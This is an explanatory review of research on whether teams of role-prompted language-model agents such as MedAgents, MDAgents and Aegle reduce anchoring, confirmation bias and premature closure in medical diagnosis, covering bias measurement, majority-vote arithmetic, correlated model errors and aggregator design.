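# Do Teams of Specialist-Role Language Models Reduce Cognitive Bias in Medical Diagnosis? The Evidence from MedAgents and MDAgents

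## Cognitive bias in diagnosis and how a reduction would be measured

A cognitive bias in diagnosis is a systematic slant in how a clinician gathers or weighs evidence. It can lead to the wrong diagnosis even when the facts pointing to the right one are available. Mull, Reilly and Myers (2015), in *An elderly woman with ‘heart failure’*, put the frequency of diagnostic error at 10% to 20%. Since 2023 several research groups have built software, including the well-known MedAgents and MDAgents, in which copies of a language model play different medical specialists, compare opinions and settle on one diagnosis. Supporters of these systems claim that a team scores higher than a single model and that it is less biased, and these two claims need different evidence.

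### A patient with the wrong label

Mull and colleagues describe an elderly Spanish-speaking woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and rheumatoid arthritis who came to an emergency department with a cough and two months of worsening breathlessness. Her son gave the history without an interpreter and mentioned that she had lost weight. A blood marker that rises in heart failure was high, and a junior radiologist thought the chest X-ray fitted congestion. The emergency resident ordered a diuretic and handed her over to the night doctor as a case of worsening heart failure.

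Her symptoms persisted. On the third day, two junior residents noticed that the senior radiologist had reported scattered faint opacities, and they suggested a lung disease. The attending physician dismissed the idea, and they did not raise it again. Her old medication lists arrived a day later and showed that she had been taking infliximab, an arthritis drug that suppresses the immune system. A heart scan that had been waiting to be read since the first day turned out normal. She had tuberculosis and died two weeks after starting treatment for it.

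Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early impression or cue and adjusting too little when later evidence points elsewhere. Here, four doctors in turn anchored on the phrase "heart failure" in the handover. Confirmation bias means seeking and reading evidence in ways that support a diagnosis already in mind. The team relied on the blood marker and the X-ray and passed over the weight loss. Availability bias makes a diagnosis seem likelier because it comes to mind easily, as heart failure does for doctors who see it often. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately against the alternatives. This patient's first problem list included heart failure but no alternatives to it.

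Single-view bias is a newer and looser term for considering a narrower range of diagnoses because of reasoning from only one perspective. In *Beyond the Individual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) apply "single-view" to a doctor or language model that takes a history alone and fixes on the prominent symptoms. A rheumatologist, for example, would presumably have asked this woman on the first day what she took for her joints.

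These terms overlap, which makes them hard to measure. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first showed anchoring with meaningless numbers. People who had seen 65 gave higher estimates of the share of African countries in the United Nations than people who had seen 10. A label such as "heart failure" is different because it brings a particular disease to mind. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that when a doctor sticks with a suggested diagnosis, the cause could be anchoring, confirmation bias or both, and that most experiments cannot tell which. They think the difference matters for correcting the bias, because a pause or a second starting point may be enough against anchoring, while confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. An experiment that plants a suggested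 diagnosis therefore measures a mixture of the two, even if its title names only one.

Evidence of something like anchoring also comes from ordinary practice. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients who had heart failure and were short of breath. In about 4% of visits, the triage nurse's note mentioned heart failure as well as the breathlessness. After adjustment for observed differences between the groups, doctors tested 8.8% of those patients for a clot in the lung, against 13.4% of the others, and took about 15 minutes longer to do so. Yet the two groups had clots at about the same rate within 30 days. Nurses do not write such notes at random, so unrecorded differences between the patients could explain part of the gap in testing.

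Premature closure is harder to observe. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to detect it by measuring reading time. They gave 58 medical students written cases, some of which had a striking but irrelevant detail near the start. With the early detail, mean accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 and reading time fell from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. The students appear to have read less carefully once they had an answer, but Al Essa and colleagues concede that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern. They had also told the students to work fast.

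### Teams, agents and prompts

A hospital multidisciplinary team is a group of specialists from different fields who review the same patient and agree on a diagnosis or a plan. In cancer care, for example, a surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist may discuss one case in a regular meeting. The members differ in training and often in what they have personally examined. Such meetings are expensive and slow to arrange, which is the main reason to simulate them. Involving several doctors offers little protection by itself. At least five handled the woman with tuberculosis, and the two who doubted the label deferred to senior colleagues.

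A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from patterns in a very large body of writing, and it answers a question by repeating this prediction word after word. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and a place in a workflow. The role usually comes from a role prompt, a few sentences at the start of the input that might tell the model to reason as a cardiologist. These sentences give the model no extra training. Five specialist agents may be one model called five times with different opening sentences, in which case they share the same knowledge and gaps. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) cautions that role simulation alone does not establish clinical validity.

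Teams are usually compared with two simpler techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency collects several answers to the same question, perhaps five, and takes the most common one. The answers can differ because the model can choose its words with some randomness. Self-consistency is an important comparison because it uses extra computation, as a team does, but has none of the roles or discussion that are supposed to improve a team's answers.

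### The test material

Five question sets recur in the research on medical agent teams.

- MedQA has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, many with a short patient description.
- MedMCQA has multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which mostly test factual knowledge.
- PubMedQA asks research questions to answer with yes, no or maybe from the abstract of a published study.
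- DDXPlus has computer-generated patients, each with symptoms, a history and one of 49 conditions.
- JAMA Clinical Challenge has difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA and its sister journals, with a multiple-choice question at the end.

An exam question presents all the evidence at once, and one of the options is always right. PubMedQA has no patients to diagnose, so a high score on it is very weak evidence about anchoring. A written case vignette is closer to practice. It describes a patient and usually asks for a diagnosis in free text, and the researcher can show it whole or in stages. In a simulated interview, the model has to ask for the evidence, and another program or an actor plays the patient. This is the only one of these formats in which a system can make the emergency doctors' mistake of never finding out which drugs the patient took.

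The format in which a model receives a case can change its score a great deal. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care on a five-step scale. They scored each model's agreement with the reference ratings, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than chance. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete record. When they were instead given a growing transcript of the nurse's conversation with the patient, every model scored lower at every stage.

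### Three meanings of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for three different things in this field, and evidence about one of them carries over poorly to the others.

One kind of bias a study can examine is the doctor's, as recorded in a case report. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) gathered 16 cases in which cognitive bias had led doctors to a misdiagnosis; the first is the woman with tuberculosis. They gave a team of agents the facts available up to the first diagnosis and checked whether it reached the correct one. A correct answer shows that the team did better with that text than the original doctors did on the ward. It doesn't show whether anything misled the model, which was not subject to fatigue or pressure to defer to a senior physician. The text may retain some of the original bias,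 for instance in a misread X-ray, but Ke and colleagues had no matching version of each case with that bias removed.

Bias can also mean a misleading cue that an experimenter adds to the prompt. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) used a case of stomach cancer to which the experimenters had added long-term painkiller use and a father with a stomach ulcer. Both details suggest an ulcer. The correct diagnosis is the same with or without them, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the added details. Older versions of ChatGPT were less accurate on cases with such details, as were junior doctors.

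The remaining sense is the model's own early commitment, without a planted cue. Srirag and colleagues found this in their triage conversations. When they deleted the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, the models' agreement with the reference shifted and stayed shifted to the end. Deleting later parts made almost no difference. Neither self-consistency with five samples nor the models' built-in reasoning fixed the problem. In a further test on 50 of the conversations, Srirag and colleagues let models and clinicians choose when to commit to a rating. Three emergency clinicians tended to wait longer than the models and scored 0.89 or better, while the best model scored 0.295. Language models had written most of the conversations, and rating urgency is a narrower task than naming a disease, but these details alone can't explain so wide a gap.

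Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested for early commitment in another way. They removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and told five leading models that they could decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option in 55% to 81% of cases. The exam format may explain part of this, since exam questions normally have a correct option to choose, but the same models also gave unsuitable direct answers to an average of 30% of open-ended health questions.

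"Anchoring" in a model describes a pattern in its answers and doesn't imply that the model thinks like a person. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found that arbitrary numbers shifted the output probabilities of small language models much as they shift human estimates, but declined to infer a shared mechanism.

### Telling less bias from a higher score

The cleanest test uses a planted cue. Run each system twice on the same cases, once as written and once with the cue, and subtract:

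drop = accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the cue

A team is less biased in this sense if its accuracy drops less than the single model's. Accuracy in one condition alone is not enough to show this, as the table illustrates with invented numbers.

| Invented results on 200 cases | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 140 (70%) | 110 (55%) | 15 points |
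| Team, outcome A | 160 (80%) | 130 (65%) | 15 points |
| Team, outcome B | 140 (70%) | 130 (65%) | 5 points |

In outcome A, the team beats the single model by ten points both with and without the cue. It is more accurate, through better knowledge or fewer slips, but just as easy to mislead. In outcome B, the team gains nothing on ordinary cases but resists the cue. A study that reported only accuracy with the cue would show 65% against 55% in both outcomes, so a reader could not tell which had occurred. A leaderboard of ordinary exam questions would rank the team level with the single model in outcome B, which would hide the team's only advantage.

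A model can be more accurate than another on neutral prompts and still lose more accuracy when a bias cue is added. *HALF* (2025) reports an example from a set of medical exam questions with optional bias cues. GPT-4.1 scored 87.5% on neutral prompts and Claude 4 scored 86.3%, but a cue in favour of the status quo lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9.8 points and Claude 4's by only 3.0.

A weakness of subtraction is that a system with more correct answers can lose more of them. A second measure avoids this by taking only the cases a system gets right without the cue and calculating the share it gets wrong with the cue. In the invented table, if the cue never turned a wrong answer into a right one, that share is 21% for the single model, 19% for the team in outcome A and 7% for the team in outcome B. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around a similar measure,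 the bias trap rate. The benchmark pairs each ordinary case with a nearly identical one in which a few decisive findings have changed, so that a different disease is correct. The rate is the share of correctly solved ordinary cases for which the model repeats the original diagnosis on the altered case.

The types of errors also help distinguish bias from confusion, since a long or odd addition to a case may simply confuse a system. If a cue suggests an ulcer and the extra errors are ulcer diagnoses, the cue has misled the reader, whereas errors scattered across unrelated diseases point to confusion. Al Essa and colleagues checked for this with their students by counting the wrong diagnoses that matched the distracting detail, and the proportion rose from 0.13 to 0.33.

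Even a smaller drop for the team would not show that the specialist roles caused it. The team and the single model have to run on the same underlying model, as Chen, Li and colleagues ensured when they ran their own system, MedAgents and MDAgents all on DeepSeek-V3.2. They also have to use a similar amount of computation. Five agents speaking in each of three rounds, plus one call to combine their views, make 16 calls to the model, so a fair comparison is self-consistency with about 16 samples. A majority vote over 16 answers may remove the effect of a cue that misleads only some of them, even without specialist roles.

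The last control is a team without specialist roles. It has the same number of agents and rounds and the same rules for combining opinions, but every agent gets the same neutral instruction. If this plain team also lost only five points in outcome B, the benefit would have come from discussion and repetition, and the specialist prompts would have added nothing. If the plain team lost 15 points and the specialists lost five, on enough cases to rule out chance, the roles would explain the difference.

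## The argument for independent specialists and a shared record

Designers of medical agent teams take their case from the hospital meeting. One doctor settles on a diagnosis too soon, and colleagues from other fields notice what that doctor missed. Chen and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in describing Aegle, their system for taking a history and writing the clinical note. Specialist agents in Aegle work separately on one structured record, and an aggregator combines what they propose. The argument needs five premises:

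1. A single reasoner commits to a diagnosis early and reads later evidence in the light of it.
2. Prompts that assign different specialties produce different views of a case.
3. Agents that work apart keep those differences.
4. A shared structured record gives every agent the same findings and keeps the findings apart from the hypotheses.
5. The aggregator can recognise a correct view that only a minority holds.

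Extra attempts at a question can raise a team's score even if several of these premises are false. But if every specialist makes the same mistake a single model would have made, combining their answers can't correct it.

### Early commitment

The triage conversations of Srirag and colleagues and the altered exam questions of Handler and colleagues are good evidence that language models commit early. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 2,005 decisions in cancer care. In 348 of these, the description lacked a fact on which the treatment depended, such as the mutations in a bowel tumour, and a good response would have been to ask for it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Zhang and colleagues describe as tuned for decisiveness, made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other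 seven models and scored no higher overall. If the tendency to commit early varies this much between models, choosing a more cautious model is an alternative to building a team, and probably a cheaper one.

Chen and colleagues attribute early commitment to doctors having too little time and to the strain of talking with a patient while forming a diagnosis. On anchoring, they cite an article by the physician Pat Croskerry about cognitive bias in doctors, but their own experiments do not measure it. These working conditions do not apply to language models, so evidence for the premise has to come from tests of models, such as the triage study.

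### What a specialist prompt changes

The most direct test of whether role prompts produce different views is *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* (Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 100 gastrointestinal cancer cases from a German hospital's tumour board (its multidisciplinary cancer meeting) and asked GPT-5 to recommend a treatment for each case in three roles: surgical oncologist, medical oncologist and radiation oncologist. They sorted the recommendations into nine categories, such as surgery or drug treatment, and compared them with the board's decisions.

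At least 94% of each role's answers contained the vocabulary of its field, yet all three roles recommended the same category of treatment in 72 of the 100 cases. The surgical and medical oncologists each agreed with the board in 84 cases, and the radiation oncologist in 78. A majority vote of the three agreed with it in 87 cases, compared with 83 for a single prompt that told GPT-5 to act as the whole board. With 100 cases, chance could easily produce a difference of four.

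The simulated specialists also went outside their fields, with the surgical oncologist making a treatment decision that belonged to another specialty in 61% of its answers. Answers that mixed specialties agreed with the board more often than answers that stayed within one (88% against 76%), so a narrow specialist view did not seem to be an advantage. Stifini and colleagues also tried a single prompt that asked for three separate expert opinions and then a consensus. With this prompt, the surgical opinion went outside its specialty in only 20% of cases and the three opinions differed much more in wording, but agreement with the board was 82%, about the same as before.

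These were treatment decisions from one model, and nine broad categories can hide real differences between plans. But no arm of the experiment ran one neutral prompt three times. GPT-5's answers may well have varied in some of the remaining 28 cases even without roles. If so, the roles account for even less of the variety.

*The Persona Paradox* (2026), by contrast, reports that medical personas strongly affected how models handled risk in emergency triage and in safety tests. The effects depended on context, though, and a more expert persona did not reliably make a model safer. A prompt can clearly change what a model does, but the evidence that a specialist title makes it notice different things about a patient is much weaker.

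### The arithmetic of a majority vote

The mathematical argument for using agents that differ comes from the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several voters answer a question, each is right more than half of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Then the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

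Take five agents that are each right with probability p. The probability that exactly k of them are right is

C(5,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k)

where C(5,k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of five. It equals 10 for three agents, 5 for four and 1 for all five. With p = 0.7, the majority is right in three situations:

- three agents right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- four agents right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
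- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

These add up to 0.837, so the team is right about 84% of the time and gains 14 points over one agent.

Suppose that in 60% of cases all five agents give one shared answer, and that they err independently only in the other 40%. A shared answer is right 70% of the time, since five copies of a vote carry no more information than one. The team's accuracy becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.837 = 0.755, or about 75%, so most of the gain from voting is lost. Even an unlimited number of agents would reach only 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 82%, which is still below the 83.7% for five fully independent agents.

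The result is worse if a misleading cue lowers each agent's accuracy to 40%. The same three terms are then 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.230, 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.077 and 0.4⁵ = 0.010, so the majority is right only about 32% of the time, eight points below a single agent. Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is wrong more often than right.

The drop in accuracy that a cue causes shows when voting protects a team. The figures below assume independent errors throughout.

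| Cue lowers one agent | Drop for one agent | Majority of five | Drop for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 90% to 80% | 10 points | from 99.1% to 94.2% | 4.9 points |
| from 70% to 60% | 10 points | from 83.7% to 68.3% | 15.4 points |
| from 70% to 40% | 30 points | from 83.7% to 31.7% | 52.0 points |

Voting halves the effect of a mild cue when agents are very accurate. When agents are right 70% of the time, voting makes the effect larger, even if the cue leaves their accuracy well above 50%. In the middle row, with the cue present, the team is still more accurate than the single agent (68% against 60%), but the cue lowers the team's accuracy more. Voting alone causes this larger drop, although designers promise that teams will be harder to mislead.

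This reasoning assumes that all wrong answers are votes for the same diagnosis. In open-ended diagnosis the wrong answers may scatter, and then two correct votes can be enough to win. If five agents are each right 40% of the time and their wrong answers never coincide, at least two are right 66% of the time. Voting is therefore a fairly good defence against scattered mistakes, but a cue that misleadingly suggests an ulcer produces wrong votes for the same diagnosis, and these add up.

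### Physicians who answer separately

Pooling physicians' diagnoses works about as well as Condorcet's jury theorem suggests. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students solve written teaching cases. The data covered 1,572 cases and 2,069 users, who each worked alone to submit a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

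Barnett and colleagues then formed groups by randomly drawing two to nine of the answers to a case. A diagnosis earned one point each time a member ranked it first, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, and the totals determined the group's ranking. A list counted as correct if the right diagnosis was in its top three. By that standard, single users were right in 62.5% of cases, pairs in about 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. When only the group's first choice counted, groups of nine were right in 70.3% of cases.

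One comparison in the study fits poorly with the argument for specialists. Barnett and colleagues identified 166 cases attempted by a specialist in the relevant field, such as a heart case attempted by a cardiologist. The specialists were right in 66.3% of them, while pairs of users from outside the field were right in 77.7% and groups of nine in 85.5%. About 70% of all users had trained in internal medicine. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from several people answering separately, without much variety in their specialties.

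The users were volunteers, nearly 80% of them were still in training, and teaching cases are tidier than real ones. Still, the finding seems to extend beyond that platform's mix of users. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* that pooling separate diagnoses also helped general practitioners, again in simulated groups.

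Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added language models to such groups. They used 2,133 cases from the same platform, with 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. Software matched different names for the same disease to a standard medical term. The researchers then combined the lists using a ranking rule like the one Barnett and colleagues used, giving more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases.

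Combining all five models produced better top-five lists than any one model did, but for the first choice alone, the combination only matched the best model. Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models outscored the average physician, because physicians and models made different errors. When a model's list missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had it in 30% to 38% of cases, and a pooled group of five physicians had it in 55% to 65%. When both were wrong, two models agreed on the same wrong first choice more often than a model and a physician did. These models are now old, and their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the pattern in the errors suggests that a team made only of models may share the same mistakes.

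In both studies, participants gave their final opinions without knowing what the others thought, and a formula then combined the opinions. One person's mistake therefore could not influence another's opinion. Discussion helps when one member knows a fact that the others lack. Somebody who knew about the infliximab could have changed the diagnosis of the woman with tuberculosis. But discussion also correlates the members' errors when some defer to others, as on her ward, and audits of medical agent teams have since measured such conformity. The 85.6% for nine pooled users therefore cannot be used to predict how well nine physicians would do in a discussion, let alone nine agents that debate.

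### Models that make the same mistakes

Physicians differ in where they trained and which patients they have seen. Agents that run on the same model and read the same record differ only in their role prompts and the randomness of their word choice. Keeping agents apart prevents them from copying each other's mistakes, but it doesn't stop them from making the same mistake separately.

Even models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on many subjects, then compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did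 so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Two related models from Meta, one of which builds on a language-only model like the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. They are probably the closest pair in the data to two copies of one model.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same underlying design. Two accurate models also shared more of their errors than two weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, design and size. If that trend holds, the models in a team will become less independent as they improve.

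A standard formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into a number of effective votes. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation r, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the worked example, where the agents share one answer in 60% of cases, r is 0.6, so five agents are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent votes.

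Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member alone 71.8%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the panel above about 2.6 votes.

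*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a more extreme case from share trading. The errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, so three models from three companies were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

None of these tasks is medical, and correlation varies with the task, but the medical evidence points the same way. One example is the 72 unanimous cases of Stifini and colleagues. Another is the pooled result of Zhang and colleagues, whose nine models came from nine different families. None of the nine gave the correct answer on 42.1% of the 2,005 cancer decisions. A fifth of those decisions came from published case reports, where Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched what the treating doctors had done. Journals favour unusual treatments,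 so a mismatch there need not be an error. On the decisions from treatment guidelines, which have a firmer standard, the figure was still 35.7%.

Copies of one model can still differ in useful ways. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that sorted speakers at city council meetings, all running on the same model but given different examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, better than any of the three. A medical team with a shared record instead gives every agent the same input and varies the job title.

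### One record for every agent

The record in Aegle follows SOAP, the usual layout of a clinical note. The subjective part holds what the patient reports, the objective part holds examination and test results, the assessment holds the diagnosis, and the plan holds the treatment. While taking the history, the agents may fill in only the subjective and objective parts. The system locks these findings once every required field has an entry or a mark that the patient could not supply one. The specialists propose diagnoses only after the findings are locked.

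For the woman with tuberculosis, a structured record would have given her weight loss its own line, shown everyone who opened it that her medicines had not been listed, and kept the words "heart failure" out until the assessment. Some evidence also suggests that structure improves written work. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) compared free-form and structured reports on difficult published cases, and the structured ones scored higher for seven of eight models. Chen and colleagues found that removing the structured record from Aegle lowered the quality of its notes more than removing any other component. In both studies a language model scored the quality of the documents, and neither study tested anchoring.

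Separating findings from hypotheses is harder than the layout makes it look. "Chest X-ray consistent with congestion" would go under objective results, but it is an interpretation, and in this case a wrong one. A past diagnosis goes under the medical history, where it looks like a fact even if the doctor who made it was guessing. The lock then stops anyone from revising such entries while specialists consider what could explain them.

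Suppose an agent enters the X-ray in those words. The cardiology, lung and infection agents all read that entry, and none has any other source for what the film showed. Each may reasonably conclude from it that the patient has heart failure. The aggregator then receives several opinions that agree, with no sign that they all rest on one line of text. Similarly, if a medicine is left out of the record, none of the specialists can take it into account. Chen and colleagues removed whole components from Aegle to see what each contributed, but they did not plant errors in its record, so it is unknown how often such an error persists into the final diagnosis.

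Suppose five agents vote independently, each is right 70% of the time, and a misleading entry lowers the accuracy of any agent that reads it to 40%. If only one agent reads the entry, the majority is still right about 76% of the time. The other four cast at least three correct votes with probability 0.652 and exactly two with probability 0.265, in which case the misled agent's vote decides, so the total is 0.652 + 0.265 × 0.4 = 0.758. If all five read the entry in a shared record, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

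This argument contains a conflict, because the designers want agents with different views but give them identical evidence. Hospital teams partly avoid this because a radiologist looks at the film and a surgeon examines the abdomen. In the simulated spine surgery department in *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), the radiologist agent worked from a written description of the scans and wrote that it had not seen the films. Letting some agents work from the raw conversation or the original image would partly fix this but would make the record less uniform. The shared record does protect against a different failure, in which an agent overlooks a finding because nobody passed it on. Which failure is more common probably depends on the quality of the history-taking.

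### The aggregator and the correct minority

If agents' errors overlap, any remaining team advantage comes from the cases where the agents disagree. The same calculation shows how many more cases the team could get right with an ideal aggregator, one that always recognised the correct view when any agent held it.

| Five agents | Majority right | Only one or two right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
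| Each right 70%, independent errors | 84% | 16% | under 1% |
| Each right 70%, one shared answer in 60% of cases | 75% | 6% | 18% |
| Each right 40% because of a cue, independent errors | 32% | 60% | 8% |

In 60% of cases with a biasing cue, only a minority of the agents give the correct diagnosis. An aggregator that counts votes gets nearly all of these cases wrong. One that could recognize the better argument, however few agents made it, would raise the team's accuracy from 32% to 92%. The aggregator therefore matters far more for resisting bias than for ordinary accuracy. However, it is often another copy of the same model and receives the same cue.

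Evidence from outside medicine suggests that recognising a correct minority is hard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kohli tried established methods that weight each model by its reliability, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

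Specialist roles may rarely produce a correct minority answer for an aggregator to recognise. In the study by Stifini and colleagues, the majority vote of three roles disagreed with the tumour board in 13 of 100 cases, and in only two of those had any role recommended what the board chose. A perfect aggregator would have raised agreement with the board from 87 cases to 89.

Bai and colleagues examined the aggregator. Their department of seven agents, including a chair that made the final decision and a deputy that could object, discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The agents' statements about each case and its risks were identical in every run, and only the prompts of the chair and the deputy changed. A chair without a persona chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs, compared with 93% for a chair with autocratic rules of conduct and 2% for one with avoidant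 rules. Every chair still planned surgery in at least 88% of decisions, so the prompts mainly changed the timing of surgery.

Some of that effect comes from the chair simply following instructions, since the autocratic rules included deciding quickly and rejecting objections. Bai and colleagues therefore also wrote prompts that described only a personality, with no instructions about treatment or procedure. These prompts still produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one. The cases have no agreed right answer on timing, so the experiment can't show which chair was wrong. It does show that the same findings can lead to nearly opposite decisions, depending on a few sentences in the prompt of the agent that combines them.

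Encouraging dissent was not enough to change the outcome. Under a consultative chair, which was required to ask junior colleagues for their opinions, the deputy raised 6.2 objections per run, compared with 3.4 with no persona. The chair still chose immediate surgery in 52% of runs, too close to 57% to count as a difference. Bai and colleagues compare this with experiments on human groups, in which discussion tends to preserve members' initial preferences.

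Consistency was also a poor guide. The autocratic and avoidant chairs reached the same decision in all three runs of a case 85% to 90% of the time, against 50% for the neutral chair. But each of these two chairs picked one option in nearly every case, which would have produced agreement by chance in 81% to 86% of cases. A hospital that took repeated agreement as a sign of reliability would have preferred the two chairs that leaned most strongly toward one option.

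How a warning reached the chair may have mattered. The program gave the chair a list of the warning signs that the neurologist agent had judged relevant to the decision. The neutral chair acted on 96% of these and the autocratic chair on 76%, though nine cases are too few to confirm that gap. When signs that appeared only in the transcript were also counted, the autocratic chair clearly neglected more than the neutral one, by 22 percentage points. The listed signs were also the more important ones, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, designers who want to preserve minority views could try giving the aggregator each dissenting finding as an item it must answer.

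## How MedAgents and MDAgents work

MedAgents and MDAgents both answer a medical exam question by having simulated specialists discuss it. *MEDAGENTS* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the older system, first released in 2023, which is meant to draw out medical knowledge that a language model already has but often fails to use when it answers a plain prompt. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues) and its earlier version, *Adaptive Collaboration Strategy for LLMs in Medical Decision Making* (2024), describe a system that first decides how large the group of specialists should be. Both systems were built mainly to improve accuracy. Kim, Park and colleagues mention cognitive bias in passing, when they discuss how random the agents' word choice should be.

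Neither group trained its own model. In the main experiments of both studies, one model played every role, so the agents may make the same errors. MedAgents ran on GPT-3.5 and, separately, on GPT-4. MDAgents ran on GPT-4 for nine of its ten question sets. Tang and colleagues suggest mixing different models in future work.

This section follows one MedQA question, which Tang and colleagues use as an illustration, through both designs. A three-month-old girl coughs, struggles to breathe while feeding and has little energy. She has never turned blue. Her doctor hears a high-pitched murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone that lasts through each contraction of the heart. These signs suggest a ventricular septal defect, a hole in the wall between the heart's two lower chambers. The task is to choose which of four options is associated with the cause of her symptoms: a deletion on chromosome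 22 (known as 22q11), a deletion on chromosome 7, or exposure in the womb to either lithium or retinoic acid. The 22q11 deletion is the best answer.

### Choosing the experts in MedAgents

MedAgents begins with two calls to the model. One sorts the question into five subfields of medicine, and the other uses the question and its answer options to pick two subfields for judging the options. The model then plays an expert in each subfield. Tang and colleagues used five question experts and two option experts on every question set except PubMedQA, where they used four question experts. In their illustration, the infant's case has experts in pediatrics, cardiology, pulmonology and neonatology for the question, and experts in cardiology and genetics for the options.

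A single model chooses the experts in one step, and its choice already depends on an early interpretation of the case. A patient whose notes begin with "heart failure" will probably get a cardiologist, but she may not get a rheumatologist or an infection specialist unless something in the text points that way. The fixed number of experts helps a little, because the model has to name five fields even when one seems enough, but it also produces some odd teams. For a question about which membrane secretes the fluid around an embryo, MedAgents recruited experts in embryology, physiology, dermatology, endocrinology and reproductive medicine, and the endocrinology expert responded that the question wasn't about endocrinology.

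The infant's team included genetics only because two of the answer options name chromosomes. A doctor seeing the child in a clinic would have no such list. Exam questions can therefore add a specialty that the symptoms alone might not have suggested, which makes the team look broader than it would be in practice.

### Separate analyses

Each question expert writes an analysis without seeing the other experts' analyses. Its prompt contains the question, a role, and instructions to interpret the condition and pick out whatever is most alarming or noteworthy. This stage of MedAgents fits the premise of independence best, but it produced little variety in the infant's case. All four analyses quoted in the illustration assume a ventricular septal defect, though they add different points, such as the danger of heart failure or the chance that a small hole closes by itself.

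In the paper's equations, the question experts don't receive the answer options. The published transcripts don't fit this well. For example, on a question about testing the Eustachian tube, which links the ear to the throat, the audiology expert discusses all four options by name. If the experts do see the options, they all start from the same short list of answers and are less likely to think of anything outside it.

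The two option experts then each receive the question, the options and all the question analyses, and judge every option in turn. Neither sees what the other writes, but both have read the same opinions before forming their own, so their judgments are no longer independent. An option expert who doubted the septal defect would have to disagree with every earlier specialist.

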